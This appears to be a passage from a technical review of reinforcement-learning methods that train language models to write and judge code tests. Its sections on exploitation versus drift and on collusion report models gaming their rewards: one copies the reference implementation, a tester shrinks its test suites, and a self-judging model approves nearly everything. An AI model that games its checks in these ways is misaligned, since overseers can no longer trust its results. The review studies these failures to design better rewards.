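ATGEN's results show that such a reward can work from the start. The "correct attack only" row in the table above comes from a tester that earned credit only for a correct test that broke its target. It did almost as well as the tester that also earned credit for accuracy and format. The model's starting ability probably explains much of the difference from TCS. Before training, the weaker of the two models that Li and colleagues used already broke its target with a correct test 6.6% of the time. At that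 rate, about a third of groups of six answers contain at least one success for GRPO to reinforce. Li and colleagues also took their faulty programs from GPT-4o-mini, whereas a tester in TCS has to find faults in programs written by the same model that writes the tests.

In *HarnessLLM*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2025) dealt with rare successes in two other ways. Their tester writes a test harness for a given faulty program. The harness is a program that generates inputs and checks the outputs. They first trained the tester to imitate successful harnesses from a larger model. Then, during reinforcement learning, a harness earned 1 if the reference program passed and the faulty program failed, 0.1 if its inputs made the two programs behave differently but its checks were wrong or too weak, and 0 otherwise.

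Liu and colleagues sample eight answers for each question. If one answer earns the partial reward of 0.1 and the others earn 0, its advantage is +2.65, the same as if it had earned the full reward of 1. But if any answer in the group earns the full reward, the group's average rises above 0.1, and every answer with partial credit gets a negative advantage. The partial reward therefore teaches the model to find revealing inputs only when no answer in the group earns the full reward. Liu and colleagues did not run the reinforcement learning without the partial reward or without the imitation stage, so their results do not show how much either contributed.

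If one part of a reward is hard to earn, a model may concentrate on another part. Li and colleagues suspected this had happened when they replaced naturally occurring faults with faults that a language model had planted on request. In the version of ATGEN that looks for a new faulty program only after the tester has broken the old one, the change lowered the share of tests that exposed a fault from 36.22% to 32.71% but raised output accuracy from 74.09% to 76.28%. Their explanation does not fit the version that looks for a new faulty program every time, where both figures fell, with accuracy going from 74.97% to 70.47%.

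### Exploitation or drift?

The experiments show at least two kinds of unwanted behaviour, though researchers often call both reward hacking. A model exploits a reward when the unwanted behaviour earns more than the behaviour the researchers wanted. It drifts when part of its answer gets worse and the reward either doesn't depend on that part or is earned too rarely to guide it.

*Kevin* (2025) describes models exploiting the reward in a related task, writing fast programs for graphics processors. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied or called the reference implementation it was supposed to improve on. When a model cannot write a correct program, such answers may be the only ones in the group with a positive reward, and GRPO's normalisation then reinforces them strongly. A stronger model cheated more subtly, rewriting the simple operations and leaving alone the ones that took more computation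 and were worth optimising. The researchers then gave no reward to any answer that still used the library's ready-made operations.

Among the testers, UTRL's shrinking suites come closest to this, because removing tests could raise the reward while making the suite less useful. UTRL's wrong tests never earned any reward, so they look more like drift, perhaps combined with the gambling described above. Code-A1 with no weight on validity is a clearer case of drift, since nothing in its reward depended on the predicted outputs. With all the weight on validity, the tester did exactly what it was rewarded for, and the mistake was rewarding only correctness.

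These results do not establish that a model intended to cheat. Lee and colleagues write that their tester collapsed "in order to maximize" the ratio of valid tests, but an update that favours high-scoring answers would produce the same result without any plan. Evidence of a plan would have to come from something else, such as reasoning in which the model works out that a shorter suite scores better. The ablations measure rewards and properties of the tests, and do not look for such reasoning.

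Drift and exploitation need different fixes. When a tester drifts, the reward has to measure what it previously ignored, as UTRL's does with its validity term. Fixing an exploit requires changing the formula itself, as Lee and colleagues did by putting a minimum in the denominator.

### Limits on the number and copying of tests

Several methods also restrict what a tester may submit. Code-A1 scores exactly five tests per answer, which Wang and colleagues chose to stop the tester from settling on a single test or writing many in the hope that some would succeed. The prompt asks for eight tests and warns that only the first few will count, which encourages the tester to put its best ones first. Wang and colleagues did not compare five with other numbers or train without a limit, so their good results do not show that the limit was necessary.

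Xu and colleagues designed TCS to request one test per call because they distrusted rewards based on the count or percentage of correct tests, but they did not train a model with either. UTRL's collapse supports their concern about percentages. Their concern about counts has less support, because UTRL's repaired validity term counts correct tests for suites of up to 12 and did not cause a similar collapse. But that term stops growing at 12 and has a small weight, so an unlimited count could still cause problems.

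Writing one test at a time takes more compute, although each test needs only 22% to 34% as many tokens as a candidate program, and the calls can run in parallel. A user who wants more tests can repeat the call. Using four tests per candidate instead of one raised the 7-billion-parameter TCS model's success rate in best-of-N selection from 48.79% to 50.53% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems.

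For comparison with the harnesses, Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen3-4B model to write ordinary tests, each with an input and an expected output, and let it choose how many to write, from 1 to 20 per answer. After training, it wrote an average of 1.96. This resembles UTRL's collapse, but here writing few tests made sense, because a single wrong test makes the reference fail and the whole answer loses its full reward. If each test has an independent 90% chance of being right, two tests are both right 81% of the time, and 20 tests are all right only 12% of the time.

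Liu and colleagues measured the same effect by combining separately sampled tests for faulty programs from the programming-contest site Codeforces. With one test, the tester correctly exposed the fault 75.6% of the time. With 20 tests, at least one input always made the faulty program and the reference behave differently, but the reference also failed at least one test in 56% of cases, so the success rate fell to 44%. A drop in the number of tests is therefore weak evidence of gaming unless the remaining tests also catch fewer faults.

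TCS's rule against copying examples has even less evidence behind it. The prompt tells the tester not to repeat an example from the problem description, and an exact copy earns no reward. Xu and colleagues call this check deliberately conservative and rely mainly on running each test on the reference. They do not report how often the model copied examples or what happens without the rule.

Liu and colleagues make the broader claim that requiring the reference to pass prevents the model from earning rewards with arbitrary invalid tests. They did not train a model without this requirement, but the claim follows from the formula for any test that the reference fails, because the formula never gives such a test the full reward. This argument does not cover a wrong test that the reference happens to pass.

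## Does passing on the reference solution make a test correct?

A test is correct only if every program that meets the specification passes it. A test can be reference-passing, meaning that the reference solution passes it, and still reject other correct programs. Those programs may behave differently from the reference on inputs that the specification rules out, and some tasks allow different answers to the same legal input.

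### An illegal input that earns full marks

Suppose the tester in the running example writes a fifth test, T5, which expects None for the empty list. The task promises a non-empty list, so a correct program may do anything with this input. A returns None because it checks the number of distinct values before picking one. B, C and D crash. E also crashes, because Python's `max` raises an error on an empty list, but E is still correct.

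| Test | A | B | C | D | E | ATGEN, target C | TCS stage 2, target C | UTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T4: [7] gives None | pass | fail | fail | fail | pass | 3 | 1 | 0.5225 |
| T5: [] gives None | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | 3 | 1 | 0.6925 |

ATGEN and TCS give full marks to both T4 and T5. UTRL gives T5 more than T4 because it counts the rejection of E as another catch. Adding T5 to the suite of T1 to T4 raises the catch rate from 0.6 to 0.8 and the total reward from 0.5475 to 0.73. If each of the five tests is its own suite and the five form a group, GRPO gives T5 an advantage of +1.37 and T4 an advantage of +0.75.

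If the dataset had used E instead of A as the reference, T5 would have crashed it and earned no credit for accuracy or for breaking C. T5's reward therefore depends on a detail of A's code that the task does not specify. If T5 later became part of a binary reward for a coder, E would earn 0 and the coder would learn to treat empty lists as A does.

### Crashes and timeouts

In stage 2 of TCS, the targeted program fails a test if it gives a wrong output, crashes or runs out of time. Xu and colleagues count crashes and timeouts to encourage tests that reveal endless loops and unhandled errors. Such failures are often real faults. C is right on every list with at least two distinct values, so only a crash can expose it, and T4 would earn nothing for exposing C if the reward ignored crashes.

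The reward does not check whether the input is legal, and illegal inputs can easily crash a program and can also make it time out. For example, if a task limits a number to a million, a tester can still write a trillion in a few characters. A reference that uses a formula answers at once, while a correct program that counts up to the number runs out of time. The target in stage 2 always has some fault, but a test can earn its reward from a failure unrelated to that fault. The tester still has to predict what the reference will return, so many illegal inputs are unlikely to earn the reward. Some outputs are easy to guess, though, such as None for an empty list.

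The bound on best-of-N selection in the TCS paper assumes that every generated input is legal, and T5 shows why it needs this assumption. T5 raises *δ*, the rate at which tests catch wrong programs, because A passes it and B, C and D fail. It does not raise *α*, the rate at which the reference fails tests. According to the bound, T5 should therefore help selection, but if E is the only correct candidate, T5 does not give E a lead over B, C or D.

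### Several right answers and faulty references

A test with a legal input can also reject correct code. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of topological sorting, in which a program has to list the points of a network so that every arrow leads from an earlier point to a later one. A network of *n* points can have up to *n*! valid orders, and a test that accepts only the reference's order rejects every program that prints a different valid one. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the further examples of tasks that allow a small numerical error and tasks that accept "YES" as well as "Yes". For these tasks, an exact comparison with the reference's output rejects correct answers that are rounded or capitalized differently.

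The reference may also be wrong. Researchers usually choose a submitted solution that passes the dataset's ground-truth tests, but it can still have bugs that those tests miss. When Xu and colleagues prepared the training data for TCS, they dropped 1,600 of 7,918 problems because no submitted solution passed all the tests.

References written by models need more checking. Zhou and colleagues had a language model invent contest problems and write two solutions for each, one fast and one slow but simple. About 86% of the fast solutions were correct. Keeping only the problems on which the two solutions gave consistent answers raised this to 94%, which still leaves about one wrong reference in 17. A faulty reference is especially harmful because the tests that would expose its fault are rejected. If C were the reference in the running example, the reward would treat T4 as wrong.

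### How common are illegal inputs?

CodeContests is a widely used dataset of contest problems, and many of its tests were generated by automatically altering existing inputs. Wang and colleagues had a language model write a validator for each problem, a program that checks whether an input meets the constraints in the problem statement. Only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests passed these validators. The researchers also ran 1.72 million human submissions on 10,166 of the problems. For more than 4,000 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions. The researchers attribute this to illegal inputs and the lack of programs that can recognise other correct answers.

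*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about references. The researchers used a language model to help produce about 200 tests for each of some 3,300 problems. Validators rejected about 30% of the tests, but the researchers observed no case in which the reference failed to run. Checking only whether the reference ran would have accepted all the tests, including the ones the validators rejected.

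Estimates of how many correct programs such tests reject in practice differ widely. Zhou and colleagues found that the tests in CodeContests rejected 46.3% of correct human submissions, and those in the repaired dataset, CodeContests+, still rejected 31.6%. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that CodeContests+ rejected only about 4% of correct submissions on 2,000 problems. They had repaired the validators and the programs that judge outputs, but on the half of the problems where they measured the effect, the rate was already below 5% before these repairs. The rest of the gap probably comes from the choice of problems and how the programs were run. Shi and colleagues used only C++ submissions and copied the contest site's compiler setup. A rejection rate therefore depends on the whole judging system as well as the tests.

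### An audit with independent solutions

In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) measured how far a single reference solution can mislead researchers who compare test-generation methods. They used accepted programs (submissions that a contest site judged correct) and faulty submissions to the same problems. They had 142 tasks for development and 114 from a separate benchmark, and repeated the experiment three times with each of two models, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen3.5-9B.

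The simplest method called the model once and got up to three tests. A second, evolution, added six automatically altered inputs to these. A third, resampling, called the model three times, so it had the same limit of nine inputs as evolution. A computer ran one accepted program on every input and used its output as the expected output. It then chose up to three tests that caught as many as possible of one half of the faulty submissions, and scored them on the other half.

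The researchers then audited the chosen tests by running the remaining accepted programs on them. If any program failed or gave a different output, they removed the test without replacing it. The table shows the gain from evolution over a single call, in percentage points of faulty submissions caught.

| Tasks | Model | Gain with one reference | Gain after the audit | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
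| Development | Qwen2.5 | 10.58 | −0.02 | 10.60 |
| Development | Qwen3.5 | 13.38 | −1.47 | 14.85 |
| Separate benchmark | Qwen2.5 | 11.58 | 2.12 | 9.46 |
| Separate benchmark | Qwen3.5 | 12.57 | 2.18 | 10.39 |

The single reference thus inflated the gain by 9.46 to 14.85 points, and all four 95% confidence intervals for the inflation were above zero. It could also mislead researchers about which method was best. With one reference, evolution did slightly better than resampling for Qwen3.5, but the difference was within the margin of error. After the audit, resampling beat evolution by 6.01 to 18.83 points for both models on both sets of tasks.

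Accepted programs can give different outputs even when a test is correct, so Liang and colleagues asked two doctoral students in software engineering to judge 300 of the 1,110 distinct inputs that had failed the audit. Working independently, the students saw the problem statement, the public examples and the input, but not how the programs had behaved or which method had produced the input. They agreed on whether the input was valid in 293 cases. After weighting the sample to represent all 1,110 inputs, the researchers estimated that both students would call 94.41% invalid and 3.60% valid, which means that invalid inputs were the main cause of the inflation.

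Both students, however, called 18 of the sampled inputs valid and worked out the right output for each. Their answers supported the first reference in 13 cases and one of the other accepted programs in one case, and were inconclusive in the other four. In three of the 18, the accepted programs gave the same output once the researchers relaxed the time and memory limits. The audit had therefore rejected some good tests. An estimated 27.91% of the rejected tests from resampling had valid inputs, compared with 2.42% of those from evolution, although the resampling estimate is based on only 50 inputs. The students did not review any inputs that had passed the audit, so nobody knows how many illegal inputs passed because all the accepted programs handled them in the same way.

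The researchers also tested whether a model writes better tests when it learns which faulty programs its earlier inputs caught, but they consider the question unresolved. Each of the two models wrote tests over three rounds with this feedback and, in a separate run, over three rounds with a placebo that shuffled which inputs had caught which programs. On the separate benchmark, true feedback changed the audited score relative to the placebo by +0.13 points for Qwen2.5 and −0.50 for Qwen3.5, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. On another 138 tasks, the differences were +1.99 for Qwen2.5 and +0.28 for Qwen3.5. The Qwen2.5 difference was just distinguishable from zero, but it fell to −0.30 when the researchers compared equal numbers of usable inputs. They had designed the placebo after seeing the first results with true feedback, and they had relaxed the entry rule for the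 138 tasks because too few qualified.

None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, so the inflation figures do not directly measure what happens in ATGEN, TCS or UTRL. The reference solution also supplied all the expected outputs, as it does when Code-A1 corrects a test. Testers in the other three methods have to predict the output themselves, which should make illegal inputs harder to exploit. But the audit measured the effect of choosing three tests from at most nine, while reinforcement learning repeats such a selection over hundreds of updates and makes the selected kinds of test more common each time.

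### Using more than one reference

The simplest remedy is to accept a test only if several independent correct programs pass it. In the running example, adding E as a second reference removes T5. In the audit by Liang and colleagues, the apparent gains of evolution fell from 10.58–13.38 points with one accepted program to 3.60–4.32 with two and 1.11–2.38 with three.

Each extra reference adds only one run per test, which takes little compute for short programs. Finding the extra references is harder, because most software has only one implementation. Contest sites have many submissions for each problem, but 23 of the 200 contest tasks that Liang and colleagues considered for the last part of their study still had too few usable accepted programs.

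A bad test can also get through because the references behave the same way. A third program for the running example might return None whenever the list has fewer than two distinct values. It would pass T5, as A does, so the test would be kept if these two were the references. When a task has several right answers, requiring both references to pass an ordinary test would throw out useful inputs, because two correct programs may print different valid orders for the same network. Liang and colleagues avoided this by choosing tasks with one exact output.

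### Checking whether the input is legal

A validator checks directly for illegal inputs. In the running example, it only has to check that the input is a non-empty list of integers, and it rejects T5 whichever program is the reference. A reward can include this check by replacing pass(*ref*, *T*) with legal(*T*) · pass(*ref*, *T*), where legal(*T*) is 1 for a legal input and 0 otherwise. T5 then receives no reward for accuracy or for the programs it breaks.

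Every task needs its own validator, and researchers usually have a language model write it. For CodeContests+, the model listed the constraints in the problem statement and wrote a program to check them. If the program rejected any of the statement's sample inputs, the model revised it. Sample inputs are legal, so this check finds validators that are too strict but not those that miss a constraint. Wang and colleagues had no automatic way to find missed constraints.

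Zhou and colleagues tried to catch both errors. Their model wrote 10 legal inputs, 30 inputs that were almost legal, and three validators, and the validator that classified the most inputs correctly was automatically kept. This selection helped only a little. On 720 recent problems, leaving it out raised the share of correct submissions rejected from 1.2% to 1.3%. A model that misreads the problem statement may make the same mistake in the validators and in the labels on the 40 inputs. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) instead gives the model the reference program along with the problem statement. This may help the model understand the task, but it could also lead the model to allow whatever the reference happens to tolerate.

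Some constraints are very hard to check. Shi and colleagues mention problems whose input must be a network with a route that visits every point exactly once, and no fast general method is known for deciding whether such a route exists. Human experts had to write or repair the validator or the output checker in fewer than 5% of the study's cases, mostly on difficult problems.

Zhang and colleagues inspected tests that had passed their validators and found that about 10% were invalid. In one problem, the input describes a tree (a network without loops) and gives the sum of each point's distances to all the others. The program must find the lengths of the connections. According to the problem statement, every valid input has a solution in which all the lengths are whole numbers of at least 1. The validator checked that the network was a tree and that the numbers were in range, but not that such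 a solution existed, so it accepted an input for which the reference solution returned several lengths of 0.

Even an imperfect validator can help. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B as a coder on the generated tests, and it scored 67.84% on LiveCodeBench with the validators and 66.02% without them. When they gave partial credit to programs that passed only some of the tests, it scored 68.39% with the validators and 67.21% without them. Partial credit offset some of the damage from bad tests. However, all these differences are small and come from single training runs.

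A better validator can also lower a test suite's measured catch rate. When Shi and colleagues repaired the validators for CodeContests+, the share of faulty submissions that the tests caught fell from 82.18% to 82.08%, because some faulty programs had failed only on illegal inputs. The drop was tiny because 99.66% of the dataset's tests were already legal, but a reward based on the number of faulty submissions caught would still favour the suite with the illegal inputs.

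### Checking properties of the output

A validator cannot help when a legal input has several right answers. The test then needs a program, often called a checker, that judges the output. For topological sorting, a checker reads the network and the printed order and confirms that every arrow points forward in that order. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) has a language model decide whether a task needs a checker and write one if so. When Shi and colleagues repaired the checkers for 1,000 problems with special judging rules, the share of correct submissions accepted rose from 95.50% to 96.62%, and the share of faulty ones caught rose from 82.08% to 84.04%.

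In HarnessLLM, the tester writes the checker as part of the harness. The checker can compare the output with a fixed answer, compute the answer with its own solution, or check for properties that any correct answer must have. A harness earns the full reward only if the reference solution passes and the faulty program fails.

Liu and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B trained to write harnesses with the same model trained to write ordinary tests. The table gives the percentage of answers that exposed a fault while the reference passed, and the percentage that the reference failed. The last two rows use programs from a stronger coder that supplied no training data.

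| Faulty programs | Fault exposed, ordinary tests | Fault exposed, harness | Reference fails, ordinary tests | Reference fails, harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+Fix (Hard) | 72.7 | 74.1 | 13.9 | 13.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 65.1 | 69.9 | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Codeforces | 72.2 | 74.4 | 21.0 | 19.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, stronger coder | 33.3 | 37.2 | 15.9 | 17.7 |
| Codeforces, stronger coder | 32.4 | 37.9 | 36.2 | 26.8 |

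Harnesses exposed more faults than ordinary tests in every row, and the gain was largest on Codeforces problems with the stronger coder. Harnesses also helped more in choosing programs. Using ordinary tests to pick the best of eight programs by Qwen3-32B raised its success rate on LiveCodeBench from 63.53% to 67.45%, and using harnesses raised it to 69.50%. Running the generators more often added few false alarms, unlike adding more ordinary tests, because one checker can be used on many inputs.

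Models need training to write good harnesses. Before fine-tuning, the reference solution failed 33.9% of the harnesses that the larger Qwen3-32B wrote on Codeforces, compared with 21.6% of its ordinary tests. The trained model relied more on fixed expected outputs as problems got harder. Both kinds of test exposed fewer faults on harder problems, but the drop was smaller for harnesses.

A property check can be too weak. To test a program that finds the second-largest value in a list, a tester might require only that the output is in the list and smaller than the maximum. On [1,2,3,4], D returns 2 and passes, although the right answer is 3. The check would catch this error if it required exactly one distinct value in the list to be larger than the output. A check can also be too strict. If a harness for topological sorting accepts only the order that the reference prints, the reference passes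 and the harness can earn the full reward while rejecting other valid orders.

HarnessLLM does not check whether inputs are legal either. It treats an input as valid if the reference runs on it without an error, both in the reward and in the published results. If A is the reference and C is the target, a harness that supplies the empty list and requires None would earn the full reward. A validator could remove that input before the harness runs, but the tester would still need a suitable check for the legal inputs.

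## What changes when coder and tester are trained together?

A tester's reward depends on both the reward formula and the programs its tests run on. If those programs never change, the tester eventually stops learning from them. Suppose the target is always program C, and the tester has learned that C crashes on a list with only one distinct value. Every test in a group then breaks C and earns the same reward, so all the GRPO advantages are zero. Li and colleagues call this limit a "fixed-difficulty ceiling".

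A fixed set of programs can stop being useful even while the tester still misses many of the faults, because the rewards are again equal when no test in a group breaks the target. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju, 2026) describes self-play experiments in which a model trains only on tasks that it solves between one and seven times out of eight, a range called the pass band. A set of faulty programs has a similar band, which shrinks as the tester learns to break the easy programs every time but still never breaks the hardest.

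In the running example, the correct tests T1, T2 and T4 catch B, C and D. F would be a more useful program for the tester. It is A with one extra condition: `s[-2] if len(s) > 1 and s[-2] else None`. Python treats 0 as false, so F returns None whenever the second-largest value is 0. F passes T1, T2 and T4, so the tester needs a test such as T6, which expects 0 for [0,5], to catch it.

Researchers have tried several ways of supplying programs like F during training. Some train the coder too, so that its mistakes change, and others search for mistakes that the current tester misses.

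### Taking turns in UTRL

Lee and colleagues started with two copies of Qwen3-4B. In the first turn they trained only the tester, while the coder supplied eight programs per task. The tester's catch rate began to level off after about 50 training steps, so they switched to training the coder.

In the coder's turn, the tester writes a suite and a computer removes the tests that the reference solution fails. The coder's reward is the share of the remaining tests that its program passes. If T1, T2 and T4 remain, programs A, E and F get 1, C gets 2/3, and B and D get 1/3. The update therefore favours F, which is incorrect, as strongly as the correct programs A and E.

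When the tester's training resumed, its catch rate had dropped from 0.63 to 0.37. Further training raised it to 0.447, recovering less than a third of the loss. Lee and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the coder's programs had become much harder to distinguish from correct ones.

The coder wrote more correct programs, but that can explain only a small part of this drop. Its accuracy on the ground-truth tests rose from about 7% to 14.1%, so the share of faulty programs fell only from about 93% to 86%. If the tester had kept catching the same proportion of faulty programs, its catch rate would have fallen only to about 0.58. Most of the drop must therefore come from faulty programs that the tests no longer caught. Some of these programs were probably closer to correct than before, and others may have fitted the tests, as F does, but the tester can learn something new from either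 kind.

After its second turn, the tester improved best-of-N selection by about 0.9 percentage points more than after its first. Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to the harder programs, but they also raised the learning rate fivefold for that turn. They did not give a second tester the same extra training against the old coder, which would have separated the two effects.

### Searching for harder programs in ATGEN

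ATGEN trains only the tester. Its programs come from GPT-4o-mini, whose parameters never change, so the coder does not learn to evade the tests. The difficulty comes from a filter:

1. The tester reads a task and a faulty program, and writes a test.
2. GPT-4o-mini receives the task alone and writes several solutions.
3. The computer looks for a solution that passes the tester's test but fails at least one ground-truth test.
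4. If it finds one, that program becomes the tester's new target.

In the unconditional mode, the computer searches for a replacement every time. In the adaptive mode, it searches only after the tester has broken the current target. For example, once the tester has broken C with T4, the computer could replace C with F, but not with B or D, which both fail T4.

Li and colleagues sample faulty programs from attempts to solve the task instead of asking GPT-4o-mini to plant faults. Planting would be cheaper, but a model that plants faults on request may produce ones that rarely occur in real attempts. In their own prompt for planted faults, the example program for adding two integers returns the sum if the first number is below 5 and 0 otherwise. Someone trying to solve the task is unlikely to write that by accident, and a tester trained on such programs could learn to look for arbitrary conditions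 instead of common mistakes. The results support sampling. Planted faults lowered the share of tests that were correct and broke their target program from 34.57% to 30.73% in the unconditional mode, in addition to the loss already described for the adaptive mode.

The adaptive search added much less than reinforcement learning did. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model wrote a correct test that its target program failed 14.37% of the time. Training on a fixed set of 16,822 task-and-program pairs raised this to 34.02%, and the adaptive search raised it to 36.99%. Li and colleagues also report 36.22% for what appears to be the same adaptive setting, so the gain of about three points is not large compared with the variation between their own figures. The tester trained on the fixed set still missed about two thirds of the faulty programs in the evaluation, which suggests that many were too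 hard for it rather than too easy.

A coder that is not updated during training also makes a limited number of useful mistakes. Raising the limit on attempts to find a suitable program from 10 to 20 increased the share of such programs from 17.1% to 23.0%, but raising it to 30 increased the share only to 23.7%.

### Opposed rewards in Code-A1

Wang and colleagues train a coder and a tester in the same step. For each question, the coder writes eight programs. The tester reads each program and writes eight test suites for it, which is white-box testing. The coder gets a higher reward when its program passes the checked tests, and the tester gets a higher reward when the program fails them.

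The tester writes 64 suites per question, but Wang and colleagues update it on only eight of them. They choose the program whose eight suites have the most varied rewards, which avoids updating on programs that all eight suites break or none do.

A tester that concentrates on the coder's latest mistakes may stop checking for old ones. Code-A1 therefore keeps a Mistake Book, which stores the tests that the coder's programs have failed on each question. Each stored test has a counter that goes up when a program fails the test and down when a program passes it. Code-A1 deletes the test when its counter reaches zero. Once a question has stored tests, the coder's reward is the average of its pass rate on those tests and its pass rate on the new ones. A program that passes every new test but only half of the stored ones gets a reward of 0.75.

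One of the paper's examples shows the kind of test a tester can write by reading the code. The task is to find all distinct triplets in a list that add up to a target. The coder's program could return the same triplet twice, but it passed the dataset's tests and those of the untrained tester. Later in training, the tester wrote inputs such as [-2,1,1,1,1], whose repeated values expose the bug.

### One model in both roles in TCS

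Xu and colleagues use a single model as both coder and tester, and each training batch can contain both kinds of task. When the model writes a program, the training code may save it in a buffer and later prompt the same model to write a test for it. The buffer keeps only programs from the most recent training steps, so the tester works on the model's current mistakes. In stage 2, the buffer accepts only programs that run but fail at least one of the dataset's tests.

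A program's reward is binary and depends only on the dataset's tests. The generated tests train the tester and later help users choose between programs. So if the dataset's tests include a case like T6, the coder could not earn a reward for F by getting the tester to overlook zeros.

### Could the two roles collude?

If one model writes both a program and its tests, it could write easy tests that the program is sure to pass. Wang and colleagues call this self-collusion and cite it as their reason for training two models. Checking the tests against a reference solution does not prevent self-collusion, because an easy test can still be correct.

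Writing easy tests can increase the model's reward only if the coder and tester share parameters and the coder's reward depends on the generated tests. Seeing the code makes this easier, because the tester can then choose inputs that the program handles well. Every training loop described here lacks at least one of these two conditions.

| Loop | Shared parameters | Tester sees the code | Generated tests reward the coder |
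|---|---|---|---|
| UTRL | no | no | yes |
| ATGEN | no | yes | no (the coder does not train) |
| Code-A1 | no | yes | yes |
| Code-A1's self-play baseline | yes | no | yes |
| TCS | yes | yes | no |

Wang and colleagues compare Code-A1 with a self-play baseline in which one model writes both the code and the tests. They assume this model would collude with itself if it could see the code while writing tests, so they hide the code from it. Because they do not try a single model that sees the code and earns its coding reward on its own tests, their results do not show whether collusion would occur.

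Their argument is that a model's reward for passing code can make up for its penalty for weak tests. Before there are any stored tests, if *v* is the validity of a suite and *p* is the program's pass rate, the rewards in Code-A1 are

`coder + tester = p + [0.5v + 0.5(1 − p)] = 0.5 + 0.5v + 0.5p`

Five correct tests that the program passes give a total of 1.5, while five correct tests that it fails give 1. A model trained to maximise this total would score higher by writing easy tests.

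GRPO, however, normally compares a suite only with other suites for the same task and program. The tester's reward is 0.5 for the easy suite and 1 for the hard one, so the update favours the hard one, whatever reward the coder receives. The argument for collusion therefore holds only if training also credits the tester's answers with the coder's reward. Sharing parameters between the two roles does not automatically do this, although training in one role can still affect the other less directly.

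Related experiments give some reason for caution. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), one model both writes answers and judges whether they meet a checklist of requirements. With naive shared training, the model came to approve almost every answer, and its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell by about 19 points over 400 steps. The shared objective rises if the model judges more leniently, even if its answers get no better. This is the closest measured case to collusion over tests, but it differs in that no program checks the judge's opinions.

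Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a problem in the opposite direction in *V1*, which trains one model to write programs and to score pairs of them, using ground-truth tests to check the scores. They report that if both programs in a pair are wrong, the coder may drift towards empty or plainly broken programs, because these are easy to score correctly. They therefore train the judging role only on pairs with at least one correct program. The ablations in the body of the paper do not include a run without this rule, so the size of the problem is unclear. A tester could have the same incentive, since a badly broken program is easy to catch. In TCS, such a program would earn nothing on the dataset's tests.

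### Shared mistakes without collusion

A coder and tester can also share a mistake even when neither gains by hiding it. Chauhan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to misread "at most *n*" as "less than *n*". The model then wrote tasks and programs to solve them, and the programs' outputs became the answer key. In the first round of one run, all 431 answers that the researchers could check followed the misreading. After three rounds of training on such keys, the model gave the true answer on at most 3% of samples in each of four runs. When the original model, without the planted misreading, wrote the programs for the key, the trained model gave the true answer on between 23% and 58% of samples.

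A reference solution gives similar protection. If a tester misreads a task, the reference fails the resulting test, which then earns less or nothing. But the reference can only catch wrong tests, not missing ones. A model that fails to handle zero when it writes F may also fail to test for zero, and if no test in any group uses zero as an input, GRPO has no successful example to reinforce. Using two models does not necessarily solve this, because UTRL and Code-A1 both start the coder and tester from the same model.

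Reading the code may even lead a tester to repeat the code's mistakes. Chauhan and colleagues cite a study by Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis in which language models' tests caught 14% of faults when written after the code and 25% when written independently. Code-A1 counteracts this during training by rewarding the tester for correct expected outputs and for tests that the code fails. When Wang and colleagues later used the trained tester to choose between programs, they hid the code from it. Xu and colleagues show their tester the code both in training and in use.

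### What the coder gains

UTRL's coder, trained on generated tests, reached 14.1% accuracy, about the same as a coder trained directly on the ground-truth tests.

In Code-A1, the coder did slightly better than one trained on the tests in the KodCode dataset. Wang and colleagues call those tests human-annotated, but the title of the paper introducing KodCode describes the dataset as synthetic. The table gives the average score on three programming benchmarks.

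| Coder's training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.21 | 60.84 | 68.35 |
| Dataset's tests | 56.23 | 65.14 | 70.37 |
| Self-play, code hidden | 55.88 | 64.67 | 70.39 |
| Code-A1 | 56.95 | 66.15 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 leads at every size, but its lead over the dataset's tests is only 0.72 points for the smallest model, 1.01 for the middle one and 0.35 for the largest. Any of the three methods achieves most of the improvement over the untrained model. Wang and colleagues sampled 32 programs per problem, which makes each score more precise but does not show how much the result would change if they repeated the training.

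Experiments with the smallest model give some idea of which parts of the loop matter.

| Tests that trained the 1.5-billion-parameter coder | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Code-A1 | 72.69 | 63.33 | 34.82 | 56.95 |
| Code-A1, code hidden from the tester | 68.66 | 62.99 | 33.34 | 55.00 |
| Code-A1, no Mistake Book | 69.66 | 63.94 | 33.73 | 55.78 |
| Fixed tests from the trained Code-A1 tester | 71.67 | 64.42 | 34.17 | 56.75 |

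Hiding the code had the largest effect, mainly on HumanEval+, which has only 164 problems, so a four-point drop there is about seven problems. With the code hidden, the two-model system also scored lower than the self-play baseline (55.00 against 55.88), so separating the models brought no visible benefit by itself. Its value in Code-A1 depends on the assumption that a single model could not safely have seen the code.

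Without the Mistake Book, the HumanEval+ score fell by three points, while the MBPP+ score rose slightly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the stored tests stop the coder from forgetting old repairs. This is plausible, but the benchmark scores do not show whether the coder without the Mistake Book repeated its earlier mistakes.

The last row suggests that the coder gains little from facing a tester that changes during training. Wang and colleagues took tests from the finished tester and used them, unchanged, to train a new coder. The new coder scored 56.75, 0.20 points below the coder from the full loop. The loop may be more important for producing a good tester than for training the coder. Similarly, a 3-billion-parameter coder trained on tests from ATGEN's finished tester did better than coders trained on tests from UTGen or from an untrained model.

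In TCS, the coder's reward does not depend on the generated tests, so any benefit to its programs must come from practising both tasks. Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps with and without test writing.

| Training | TACO | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.63 | 14.38 |
| Writing tests only | 7.85 | 15.95 |
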